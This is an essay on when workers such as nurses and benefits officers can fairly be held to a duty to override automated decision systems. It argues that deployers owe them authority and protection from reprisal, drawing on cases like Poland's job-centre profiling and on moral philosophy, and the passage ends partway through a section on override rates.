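# Authority and protection from reprisal as conditions for human override of automated systems

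## What is a duty to override an automated system, and who has one?

An override duty is an obligation to overrule or stop an automated system when it goes wrong. The person who holds the duty is the overseer, such as a nurse who gets alerts from software that tracks her patients' vital signs, or a benefits officer who sees a computed risk score next to each claim. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, usually the overseer's employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in a way close to ordinary usage. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight means that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

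Few people object to having someone catch an automated system's mistakes, but they disagree about what a deployer owes the employee who gets that job. One position is that the duty is fair only if the overseer has the power to stop the system, time to use it, and protection from punishment for using it. Others worry that people who can overrule a good system without facing consequences will often overrule it badly.

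### How a recommendation reaches a worker

An automated system uses data about a case, such as a patient's record or a claimant's work history, to produce a score, a category, an alert or a proposed decision. Some systems act on this output directly, and a person has to reverse the action afterwards. With others, known as decision-support systems, a person decides whether to act on the output.

The difference between recommending a decision and making one can be small. Before a person sees a recommendation, the software has already filtered the data and drawn inferences from them. The EDPS report argues that if the person then accepts the output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final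 say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool's assessment.

In most workplaces, other people also stand between the system's output and the worker who has to act on it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a system at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, flagged a newly arrived woman with dangerously low blood pressure as a possible case of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol for a sepsis flag was to give intravenous fluids quickly, and the charge nurse told a nurse named Adam Hart to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises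 blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is mostly Hart's account (the hospital would not comment on the case), and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But the sequence matters because the alert became a protocol step and then an order, so by the time Hart objected to the software, he was disobeying a colleague.

### Override and halt

An override is a person's decision to set aside or replace a system's recommendation or decision in one case, whereas a halt stops the system altogether. Hart overrode the system but did not halt it, since the sepsis alerts continued for every other patient in the building.

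The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, separates overriding a system's output from stopping the system. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one clause covers a person's ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the next covers a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state. Which ability an overseer needs depends on what the system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a factory robot, which might need a stop button or manual control, with software that assesses university applications. For the software, it might be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

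The stakes also differ, since a bad override affects one patient or applicant, while a needless halt can idle a production line. But a halt is the better remedy when the fault lies in the system rather than the case, because an overseer who corrects the same error forty times a day protects only the people whose files she reviews. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore calls for both a task description that explicitly mentions overriding and a formal "stop-the-line" mechanism that operators can use when they suspect a systemic fault.

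Deference is the opposite of overriding and means following an automated recommendation, whatever the reason. Workers defer for three reasons that all produce the same log entry. Often they defer because the system is right. Sometimes they defer because of automation bias, a tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Other times they know the advice is wrong but are afraid to say so.

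### Who holds the duty, and where it comes from

Nurses are the most familiar case. Many hospitals run software that raises a deterioration alert when a patient may be getting worse, and someone at the bedside has to decide whether the alert is correct. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert.

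Benefits officers hold a similar position in public administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. The client advisers who met the job seekers were the designated human supervisors, and on paper they could change the classification.

A reviewer of account suspensions acts after the software's decision has taken effect. Software at a delivery or ride-hailing company locks a driver out, the driver complains, and the reviewer either confirms the suspension or overrides it by restoring the account. By then the driver may have lost days of income. A machine operator has only seconds or less to act. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who presses the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a fellow worker, and they count that reflex as a real decision.

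The duty can come from law, from the rules of a profession or from a job description. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the EU's data protection regulation, the AI Act and the directive on platform workers among the measures that mandate human oversight. These laws mostly place obligations on organizations. Under the AI Act, for example, the deployer must assign oversight to suitable people (European Commission, *Article 26*), and the individual acquires the task through that assignment.

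Professional rules bind the individual directly. *Provision 4*, from the American Nurses Association, the professional body for registered nurses in the United States, holds nurses accountable for their choices "to take or not take action" and treats technology as an aid to their knowledge and skill, never a replacement. An earlier edition of the rules was blunter, holding nurses accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure", as quoted in *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022). The current edition, the Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025), also forbids nurses to knowingly delegate nursing assessment to "any technology-based interface" and adds that an employer's policies do not relieve a nurse of responsibility for delegation decisions.

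Job descriptions are probably the most common source of a duty to override for suspension reviewers and machine operators. An employer can add or remove such a duty easily, but it has no such control over a nurse's professional duty, which applies in every hospital where she works, however that hospital has set up its software.

### What an overseer may lack

An overseer can fail to correct a system for want of knowledge. At UC Davis Health in California, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit worked with a chest sensor that sent them alerts about changes in vital signs without specifics. One of them, Melissa Beebe, told Scientific American that she often followed alarms that led nowhere. Nobody can sensibly overrule a warning without knowing what it is a warning of. (The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year.)

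An overseer may know what is wrong but have no technical means of acting on it. The interface may have no override control, or the control may do nothing. Sterz and colleagues call a control that does nothing a "pseudo-option", and they note that an option available for only a split second is hardly better.

The third thing an overseer may lack is institutional standing, meaning their position in the organization. Advisers in Poland's job centres had the formal right to reclassify people, but they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. In some offices, according to the EDPS report, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The lack of training was a problem of knowledge, but the workloads and the managers' resistance were problems of standing that better software would not have fixed.

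Other writers group these conditions differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts authority as part of an overseer's capability, along with skill, willingness and awareness of the situation, and treats cost, effort and company policy as questions about whether an intervention is feasible. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer have causal power, adequate knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Both schemes are useful for predicting whether oversight will work, but they spread the things an employer controls across several headings. It is better to keep those things together when judging whether a duty is fair, because only the deployer can grant standing, whereas a worker can study and an engineer can add a button.

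Standing has three parts. The first is authority, which is permission to intervene on one's own judgment. Beebe lacked it on another occasion, when an alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukemia, but hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved the override, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Such a rule may be quite reasonable, since a second opinion catches some bad overrides, but it meant that Beebe could only ask for an override. Sometimes there is no one to ask. In the composite nursing shift that opens *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a nurse spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the scheduling software and finds no one.

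The second part is freedom from output pressure, which means having enough time to think a case through. Seven current and former nurses on the telephone advice lines of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, described working under that pressure. Nurses are free to take longer over a case, but those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism from management, according to KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026).

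Output pressure also shaped Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS report classifies this as a failure of the reviewers' intentions, which seems odd because the report itself traces those intentions to management's targets.

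The remaining part is protection from reprisal. A reprisal is any disadvantage, such as dismissal, discipline or a worse rating, imposed on an overseer because she overrode or halted a system. The EDPS report says that operators can exercise real agency only if they do not fear implicit or explicit consequences for overriding, and that this fear is strongest when the system may later turn out to have been right.

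The body that imposes a duty often cannot protect the person who carries it out. The American Nurses Association, for example, tells nurse leaders to let staff raise concerns, or even refuse an assignment for which they feel unprepared, "without fear of reprisal", but it cannot discipline the hospital or the manager. Elsewhere it acknowledges that organizations may retaliate, and still asks nurses who stay in an ethically compromised workplace to keep speaking up.

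### The discharge nurse

On a hypothetical surgical ward, software checks every patient's record each morning and recommends who can go home. Today it recommends discharging a man in his seventies, four days after bowel surgery. His temperature, blood pressure and blood tests are all within limits. But a nurse on the ward thinks the recommendation is wrong, because she has watched him stop for breath twice on the way to the bathroom, and his record doesn't include this.

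Her screen has an override button that stops the discharge until a doctor has seen the patient, but hospital policy requires her to get her supervisor's consent before she presses it. The hospital also rates its nurses on how often their decisions agree with the software. A measure that rewards agreement with a system or penalizes departure from it is an adherence target.

The discharge nurse has some knowledge and all the technical means she needs to override the software. Her authority depends on her supervisor, and instead of protecting her, the hospital marks her down for the override it expects of her. The case leaves open whether she is right about the patient. Breathlessness after surgery can be harmless, and the software may have been right about many similar patients.

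### The double bind

If she lets the discharge go ahead and the man comes back two days later in an ambulance, her colleagues, his family and perhaps the licensing board will want to know why a trained nurse who had seen him struggling for breath did nothing. If she instead finds the supervisor, gets consent and presses the button, her rating goes down. This puts the overseer in a double bind, because people blame her for following the system when it errs and her employer punishes her for overruling it.

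Liz Ortega, a member of the California State Assembly, used the phrase about health care workers in a 2026 interview for Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*. On September 30, the governor vetoed a bill she had written against such reprisals, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. David Simon of the hospital association objected that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient. That is a serious point about overrides that turn out badly, but an adherence target treats good and bad overrides the same, as a comparison of the discharge nurse's four possible outcomes shows.

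| | The patient is fit to go home | The patient is not fit to go home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She follows the system | No cost to her | Blame for the harm |
| She overrides it | Lower rating, and complaints about a wasted bed | Lower rating |

The nurse is worse off for overriding the system whether it is right or wrong, even if she has just kept a patient out of danger. Following it hurts her only if the system is wrong, the patient comes to harm and somebody traces the harm back to her. If the software is usually right, a nurse who thinks only of her own position will defer to it, even when she has good reason to doubt it.

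## Does being able to override include being permitted and safe to do so?

The discharge nurse has a button that works, but neither the authority to press it alone nor protection if she does. Someone who thinks the hospital is asking too much of her could argue as follows:

1. A person ought to do something only if she can do it.
2. An overseer without institutional standing cannot override, in the sense of "can" that matters for duties.
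3. So an overseer without institutional standing has no duty to override.
4. So either the duty lapses, or someone must supply the standing that makes it possible.

The argument is valid, so a critic must dispute premise 1 or premise 2. Premise 1 has many defenders. Premise 2 is weaker because it treats lack of authority, lack of time and fear of punishment as though each made an overseer unable to act.

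### Ought implies can

Premise 1 is the principle "ought implies can", which philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant. For example, a lifeguard has no duty to be on two beaches at once, even if people are drowning at both.

How far the principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses people depends on what "can" means. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends a precise version, on which a person has an obligation at a given time only if she has both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it at that time. Ability consists of skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that lets her use them. A strong chess player whose opponent refuses to play has the ability to win but not the opportunity. The obligations are pro tanto, meaning that some reason supports them but other reasons may outweigh it.

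Vranas derives the principle that "ought" implies "can" from three premises. If someone has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it. If she has a reason to do it, doing it is one of her potential actions. Her potential actions are, by definition, those she has the ability and opportunity to perform. He admits that the second premise may be more controversial than the principle itself, though it sounds almost like a tautology to him.

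A common objection is that people could escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfill them. Vranas imagines a student who promised a paper by 9 a.m., went to the movies instead, and at 8:57 has nothing to hand in. He thinks her obligation expired once she could no longer meet it, and that new obligations usually replace an expired one. He supports this with a case in which you promised to return a friend's rare book by nine this morning but lost it abroad, and the only other copy is on sale now at a price you can easily afford. You ought to buy that copy for your friend. It would be odd to add that you also ought to return the lost one by nine, so that obligation must already have expired.

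An overseer's duties change in the same way. A nurse who opens the record after the patient has left can no longer stop the discharge, but she can telephone him, and she now ought to.

Robert Stern argues that the usual arguments for the principle are too weak to justify limiting people's duties to what they are able to do. Wilmot-Smith holds that people can have legal obligations they are unable to meet, while *Legal Obligation and Ability* defends the opposite view. If Wilmot-Smith is right, a statute could require an overseer to do something she cannot do, although punishing her for failing might still be unfair. The argument about the discharge nurse concerns what she morally ought to do, and premise 1 is plausible enough to grant for moral duties.

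### Ability, opportunity and authority

A tennis player at the service line with a ball and a racquet has what philosophers call the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which also separates abilities that people can use in many conditions from those they can use in only a few, such as being able to serve only when there is no wind.

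Training gives an overseer the general ability to catch a bad recommendation, but her specific ability to catch one at a given moment depends on her screen, her caseload and how much time she has. A hospital can therefore certify every nurse on a ward as competent to oversee the software and still run the ward so that none of them can do it. Nurses who reliably catch errors when the ward is quiet may also miss them when it is busy.

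A lack of time can make premise 2 literally true, as when a control is live for only a split second. Output pressure often works differently. The advice-line nurses at Kaiser Permanente could take longer over a call, but their employer penalized them for doing so. Such pressure should be classed as reprisal, even though everyone involved would describe it as a shortage of time.

Authority is a normative power, meaning a power to change what other people must or may do. This makes it different from a skill or an opportunity. When a tennis umpire calls a ball out, the players have to accept the call. A spectator with good eyesight and a better view may shout "out" a moment earlier, but the shout doesn't change the score because the spectator has no authority to make the call.

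Many overrides, like an umpire's call, work only because rules give them effect. When the discharge nurse presses her button, the ward is supposed to keep the bed and a doctor to come. The hospital's rules give her press that effect only once her supervisor agrees. Until then, she is in the spectator's position and cannot override. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues count an option as a pseudo-option if the workplace ignores by default what the human does.

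People can usually halt a machine without having the authority to do so, because an emergency stop works for whoever hits it. A cleaner with no authority over a factory robot can stop it, and ought to if it is about to crush someone, though she may get into trouble afterwards. A factory that forbids operators to stop the line without a manager's approval cannot also hold them to a duty to stop it on their own judgment. But they still have a duty to save a person from the robot, because that duty doesn't come from the factory and the factory's rule doesn't cancel it.

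A person with incomplete authority still has a duty, but a smaller one. The discharge nurse should find her supervisor and describe what she saw in the corridor, because she is able to do that. If the supervisor refuses to act, the nurse has done what she could, and the decision to send the man home is the supervisor's. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada who objected to the sepsis protocol, could override it only in part. He could refuse to give the fluids himself, which took nerve rather than authority, but a physician had to change the treatment.

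### A frightened overseer can still press the button

Suppose the hospital drops its consent rule but keeps its ratings. The nurse now has permission and time, and pressing the button will stop the discharge. The only remaining obstacle is what will happen to her afterwards. Premise 2 still implies that she cannot override, which looks false.

The political philosopher David Estlund worked out the distinction behind this objection in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), which discusses theories of justice that seem to ask more unselfishness than people have. Estlund grants that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. But people often fail to do things they could easily do, and that is a fault in the people rather than in the duty.

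The hard cases lie in between, where someone cannot bring herself to act. Estlund proposes that a person is able to do something if, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed". By this test, a person is not able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, although she might do it by luck. Estlund also describes Bill, who is too selfish to take his trash to the dump and leaves it by the roadside. Bill is able to take it there. He may sincerely report that he can't find the will, but Estlund thinks it would be silly to conclude that he is therefore permitted to litter.

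Estlund imagines people lining up behind Bill with the same plea, and it excuses none of them, even if the line contains all of humanity. The same reasoning applies to overseers. If a survey found that nine in ten nurses were too afraid of a bad rating to override, that fear would explain many bad discharges, but on Estlund's view it would not release any nurse from the duty.

Vranas's "can" is just as broad. On his definition, a person can do something even if she would die doing it, or if she can't make herself do it, like someone who can't bear to put an arm into a cesspool to get her wallet back. *Non-ideal accessibility*, a paper on the same principle, suggests that philosophers define "can" this broadly mainly to avoid excusing people from moral obligations too easily. Sterz and colleagues also warn against confusing a pseudo-option with a real but unattractive one, and pressing a button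 that will cost you your bonus is an unattractive option.

A narrower reading of "can" requires a person to be psychologically as well as physically able to act. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* takes this version of the principle from the philosopher Haji. David Wiens challenged Estlund's claim that a person who cannot bring herself to act may still be able to act, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) concludes that Estlund's objection fails, but that he could reach a similar conclusion by a different route.

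Even if these critics are right, their argument gives little support to premise 2, because it concerns people who cannot muster the will to act. Most overseers who defer under pressure can. The discharge nurse knows the consequences of overriding and of deferring, and she chooses the option that is less bad for her. A nurse in a panic might be psychologically unable to press the button, and perhaps she has no duty to press it, but an argument limited to such cases cannot support a general claim about overseers who lack protection. Premise 2 is false as far as reprisal is concerned.

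### The reply from fairness

Even if the nurse has a duty, she may not be to blame for failing in it. Estlund himself accepts that people can have excuses. He imagines someone who could save several lives by crossing a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon floor, but is too frightened of heights to step onto it. He thinks she still ought to cross, but that her fear reduces how much anyone can blame her for not crossing.

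Estlund adds the condition that the fear must really be what stops her. If she could make herself cross the bridge to save a cat, or to save people of her own race, something other than a fear of heights is stopping her. The same test applies to an overseer. If a benefits officer says he is too afraid of his manager to correct a wrong score, but corrects it whenever the claimant shares his nationality, his fear is a poor excuse for leaving other claimants' scores wrong.

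In a 1961 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who gave the classic account of why excuses matter, wrote that the law should punish people only if they had normal capacities for obeying it and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". The second condition matters most for overseers, because someone can be sane, trained and well informed but still be in a situation that gives her no fair chance to do the right thing.

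Hart also thought that this requirement does not depend on results. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy 34*, he rejected Jeremy Bentham's attempt to justify excuses by their good effects, because punishing people who have an excuse might sometimes produce better effects. A hospital might argue that nurses will override more bad discharges if it blames every nurse who doesn't, including those who were afraid to. That might be true, but Hart would answer that society may fairly enforce its rules only against people who had the opportunity to avoid punishment. The discharge nurse in her double bind lacks that opportunity, because neither of her choices is safe.

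*Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin, 2013) turns Hart's remark into a theory in which a person is responsible for a wrong only if she has both normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the capacity to recognize what she ought to do and to act on it. She has situational control if nothing outside her, such as a threat, takes away her fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Insanity excuses a person because it damages competence. Duress, such as a robber's threat to hurt a man's family unless he drives the getaway car, leaves the driver's competence intact but removes his situational control.

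Brink and Nelkin considered making the opportunity to avoid blame the central idea of their theory of responsibility, but decided against it. A theory of responsibility has to explain blame, so using blame in the explanation would be circular. They also thought it would make the theory too concerned with the agent's own moral record. Their choice helps with the discharge nurse's case because, besides the risk to her reputation, the hospital puts her at a disadvantage if she treats a patient properly.

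This supports a different argument about the threatened overseer:

1. It is fair to blame someone for failing in a duty only to the extent that she had a fair opportunity to carry it out.
2. A serious threat of reprisal takes away some or all of that opportunity.
3. So while the threat stands, it is unfair to blame her fully for failing to override.

This argument holds even if she is able to press the button. It also proves less than the original argument was meant to, since it doesn't remove the duty to override.

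### How large must the loss be?

Not every threat excuses wrongdoing. The standard case of duress is a threat of physical harm to someone or to a person they love, and losing a few points on a rating is much less serious. Brink and Nelkin describe a test that sorts threats by comparing the evil the person faces with the evil her wrongdoing would cause.

If the threatened evil is worse than the evil of giving in, giving in is justified, so the person does nothing wrong and the duty no longer applies. If the threatened evil is smaller but still substantial, giving in is wrong but excusable, provided that the pressure was more than a person should be expected to resist. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that American states have used in drafting their criminal laws, the test is whether "a person of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist. The excuse is not available to people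 who are responsible for being under duress.

Suppose the nurse would lose $200 of her annual bonus, and the man might die at home. A person of reasonable firmness would press the button, so a nurse who doesn't has little excuse. Now suppose she would lose her job, and the software's mistake would only keep a healthy patient in hospital for one more night. Her loss would be much worse than his, and it is hard to believe she has a duty to give up her livelihood to spare him that night. Estlund denies that reluctance can cancel a duty, but he grants for the sake of argument that an unreasonably demanding duty is no duty at all. If so, she *could* override, in his terms, but has no duty to.

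The difficult case is one where a clinician would lose her job for overriding the system, but her patient might die if she doesn't. She ought to override, and it would be wrong not to. Still, most people would blame her less than a colleague who failed to override for the same patient while facing no threat. Brink and Nelkin treat both competence and situational control as matters of degree, so she could be partly responsible.

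The greater the danger to the patient, the greater the loss must be before the nurse can fairly refuse to bear it. A threat that would excuse her from correcting a billing error would not excuse her from stopping a lethal dose.

An overseer seldom knows that the system is wrong, however, so she has to weigh chances as well as harms. If her override has probability *p* of preventing a harm of size *H*, and her employer has probability *q* of responding with a loss of size *L*, she has to compare *pH* with *qL*. If the nurse thinks there is one chance in twenty that going home will seriously injure the man, and she is certain to be fired for keeping him, the balance is much closer than when the injury was certain. The double bind is worst in doubtful cases like this, which are also where a second look by a human is most useful, because obvious mistakes are easier for everyone to catch.

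A single drop in a nurse's rating for overriding the system may be trivial, while fifty could end her career. A fair judgment of the nurse therefore has to add up the losses, as an adherence target does at the end of the year. Judging each override separately, by whether a reasonably firm person could bear the loss, would be a mistake because she could nearly always bear one more.

Other factors also affect whether deference is justified or excused. Brink and Nelkin allow that people may be entitled to give their own interests extra weight when comparing harms, which would justify more deference than an impartial comparison. They also consider a version of their theory in which competence and circumstances interact, so that pressure from friends might excuse a teenager but not an adult. By the same reasoning, a nurse in her first month has a better excuse for yielding to a supervisor than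 a colleague with twenty years on the ward. Professional rules, however, can leave less room for deference. The American nursing code asks nurses to keep speaking up even where their employers may retaliate, which is much more firmness than most jobs expect.

An overseer who fears a loss also has a better excuse for not overriding than one who would only miss a gain. Estlund contrasts the person at the glass bridge with a doctor who can't bring himself to work four extra hours a week to treat a dozen more patients, but would happily do it for slightly higher pay. The doctor's excuse is much weaker. An overseer who wants a bonus for high adherence is more like the doctor, and one who will lose her home if she is fired is more like the person at the bridge.

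### Why authority and protection come apart

An overseer who lacks authority often cannot override the system at all, in which case she has no duty to do so and needs no excuse. If she has authority but no protection from reprisal, she usually does have the duty, but the threat reduces her blame for failing to carry it out. The threat removes the duty only when her loss would outweigh the harm she could prevent.

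A well-meant reform can make an overseer's position worse. A deployer that grants authority first and promises protection later makes its overseers easier to blame. When the hospital drops the consent rule but keeps the ratings, the nurse's duty to ask becomes a full duty to override. Before the change, she could report her worry to the supervisor and leave the decision there. Now she must decide herself and still faces the lower rating, and if she defers, she can no longer point out that she lacked permission.

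### Two accounts of oversight that include standing

Engineers who design shared control between drivers and highly automated cars used four concepts to work out how much of the driving each should do: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability includes skill and resources such as time, tools and staff. Authority is what someone is allowed to do, and it can be authority to control the car or to change who controls it. In one example, the driver may take control or hand it over, while the automation may only propose a change.

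Their main rule is an ordering. The share of control for which someone is responsible should be no larger than the share for which she has authority, and her authority should be no larger than her ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

They defend the rule by arguing that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for more than they have the authority and ability to do, and unwise to give authority to people who lack the ability to use it.

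If the software on the surgical ward recommends thirty discharges in a morning, the hospital holds the nurse responsible for all thirty, but she has time to check only ten properly and can't block any without consent. Under the rule, her responsibility for stopping discharges should be zero. If the hospital lets her block discharges on her own, she can be responsible for ten, but somebody has to give her more time for the other twenty or take over the job. Announcing that she "has the final say" on all thirty would give her authority over patients she has no time to see.

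The engineers' framework does not account for reprisal, perhaps because drivers are not rated on whether they obey the car. A nurse with plenty of time and full permission to override satisfies the framework's ordering even if the hospital will fire her for overriding. The framework does recognize that people outside the driving task, such as developers and accident investigators, determine how much control and responsibility each party has. In a hospital, those people would include the managers who write the rating scheme.

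Sterz and colleagues come closer to covering all of standing, but they spread it across four conditions: causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. In their account, the first three together make an overseer morally responsible for reducing the risk, and she is effective if she also meets the fourth. They summarize this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

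Sterz and colleagues connect authority mainly with causal power. Time pressure can damage causal power and knowledge, while threats mainly damage intentions. For example, an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output pass because she doubts that she can explain herself. Sterz and colleagues count that as a failure to have fitting intentions, and they say the same about conflicting roles. A manager who must both keep a hiring process fair and invite only the best candidates may neglect fairness when the two duties conflict. A nurse who must both protect patients and empty beds faces the same problem.

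The overseer who fears a bad rating still has her causal power, her knowledge and probably her self-control, so she is fully responsible under the formula. But she no longer intends to do what the role requires, so she is ineffective, and the hospital would have an overseer who takes the blame without reducing the risk.

To avoid this, the formula needs Brink and Nelkin's idea of situational control, which could fit under self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe a person with self-control as "free in their actions in a relevant sense", but don't settle whether a threat can take that freedom away. If a grave enough threat can, then an overseer under such a threat is less than fully responsible, as she should be. This reading would also keep the account from treating a threat by management as a flaw in the worker's intentions.

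*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the four conditions and links them to research on job design. It sensibly suggests that people are more likely to have the right intentions when their work is motivating and satisfying. But its advice is for interface designers, who can't remove an adherence target.

### Why the deployer owes the standing

If overseers need standing, someone has a secondary duty to create the conditions that allow overseers to carry out their own duty. The deployer is the natural candidate, because it assigns the role, profits from it and controls the working conditions.

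Control is the strongest of these grounds. The principle that ought implies can applies to organizations as well as to nurses, so a secondary duty has to fall on someone able to fulfil it. A licensing board can tell a nurse to use her own judgment, but it can't rewrite the hospital's consent rule or change how the hospital rates her. The software vendor can add a button and explain the scores, but the hospital can change its rules and ratings at any time.

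Being able to help does not by itself create a duty to help, so it matters that the hospital made the nurse the safeguard against the software's mistakes. She did not volunteer for that job, and the hospital relies on her to do it. An employer that sends a roofer up a ladder owes him a sound one, but a passer-by who happens to own a better ladder does not owe it to him. The nurse took the job and accepts the pay, as a defender of the hospital might point out. That is a reason for her to do the work, including the tedious parts, but it is hardly a reason to think she agreed to be punished for doing it well.

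Profit is the weakest of the three grounds, since Poland's job centres made no profit from sorting the unemployed and still owed their advisers the means to correct the sorting. Benefit is a better ground. A hospital that deploys the software, for example, gets faster decisions and can assure patients and regulators that a human is watching. When a nurse's rating drops because she overrode a bad recommendation, she bears part of the burden of providing that assurance, while the hospital keeps the benefit.

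These grounds can place the duty on different organizations. For example, a staffing agency may assign a nurse to a ward where the hospital writes all the rules. In such cases, the secondary duty should usually fall on the organization with control, because the other can't carry it out. The agency should still at least ask about the rules before it sends the nurse. How to divide the blame if a patient is harmed is a separate question.

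Estlund's objection counts against the hospital, though it first seemed to help it. The nurse's duty usually survives her fear, so the hospital is threatening to punish her for doing what she ought to do. If fear cancelled the duty, the threat would merely excuse her from a task. The more serious the danger to the patient, the clearer her duty is and the harder the threat is to justify.

A deployer might still say that it can't afford more staff or a gentler rating scheme. Estlund discusses the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Some philosophers conclude that he ought to refuse. Estlund takes no side on that, but he argues that a duty to do two things together doesn't imply a duty to do one of them alone. Similarly, a hospital that ought to appoint an overseer and give her standing hasn't met half of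 its duty by appointing her. If it won't change the consent rule or the ratings, it may do better not to call the nurse a safeguard, and to let the software recommend discharges only for patients whom a doctor will see before they leave.

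## How often do workers overrule automated recommendations, and what stops them?

An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that the people overseeing it reject. Rates in real workplaces range from under 1% to about 80%. They are hard to compare because some jobs require a written explanation for overriding the software and others require nothing.

### Poland's job centres

Workers very rarely overruled the profiling system in Poland's job centres. The system used a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, and a counsellor completed the rest by interviewing the unemployed person. Each answer earned up to 8 points, and the total put the person into one of three profiles. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II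 and 33% in profile III. People in profile III could apply for hardly any help, and they had no right of appeal.

The counsellor could change a profile before approving it. According to 2015 ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, yet 49.3% of them had changed a profile at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014. If she profiled each of them once and changed 0.58% of the results, she changed one or two, so hardly anyone overrode the software regularly. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), a later study by the same two sociologists, put the rate below 4%.

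To override the system, the counsellor had to type in a justification. A green warning on her screen reminded her that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect them all. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count the extra time and the prospect of ministerial checks among the reasons counsellors were reluctant to override, but they don't estimate how much each one mattered.

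Counsellors had little time to form their own view. At one short-staffed office, interviews took about seven minutes each and staff interviewed 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most interviews lasted four minutes or less.

The ministry's training materials also described the power to override rather narrowly, as a way to change a profile when a counsellor sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. This covered people gaming the interview, but gave less encouragement to a counsellor who thought the scoring itself was wrong.

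The 0.58% figure understates how much the counsellors decided. It counts only changes made after the software had produced a profile, but counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they entered. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. Some counsellors picked the closest answer, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the scoring.

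The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital-rights group that had published a report on the system the year before, objected mainly to its secrecy and to discrimination. In the HIIG article, Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote that report, writes that many clerks treated the computer as "a definitive decision-maker", while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Such adjustments can help or harm the client, and the ministry's count of overrides misses them when clerks make them by choosing different answers.

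*How Context Matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the same job centres, criticizes earlier research for focusing on the limits of human attention and finds that policy, organization, professional norms and technology also shape how well frontline staff oversee the software. This fits the history of the Polish system, but we can't tell from this list of influences how many wrong profiles each one let through.

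### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their software much more often. Workers on the county's hotline take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. The tool labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if it scores the risk that a child will have to leave home at 18 or higher. Despite the name, a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves, which is the same kind of rule the discharge nurse works under.

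*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the software had labelled mandatory, so they overrode the label about a third of the time.

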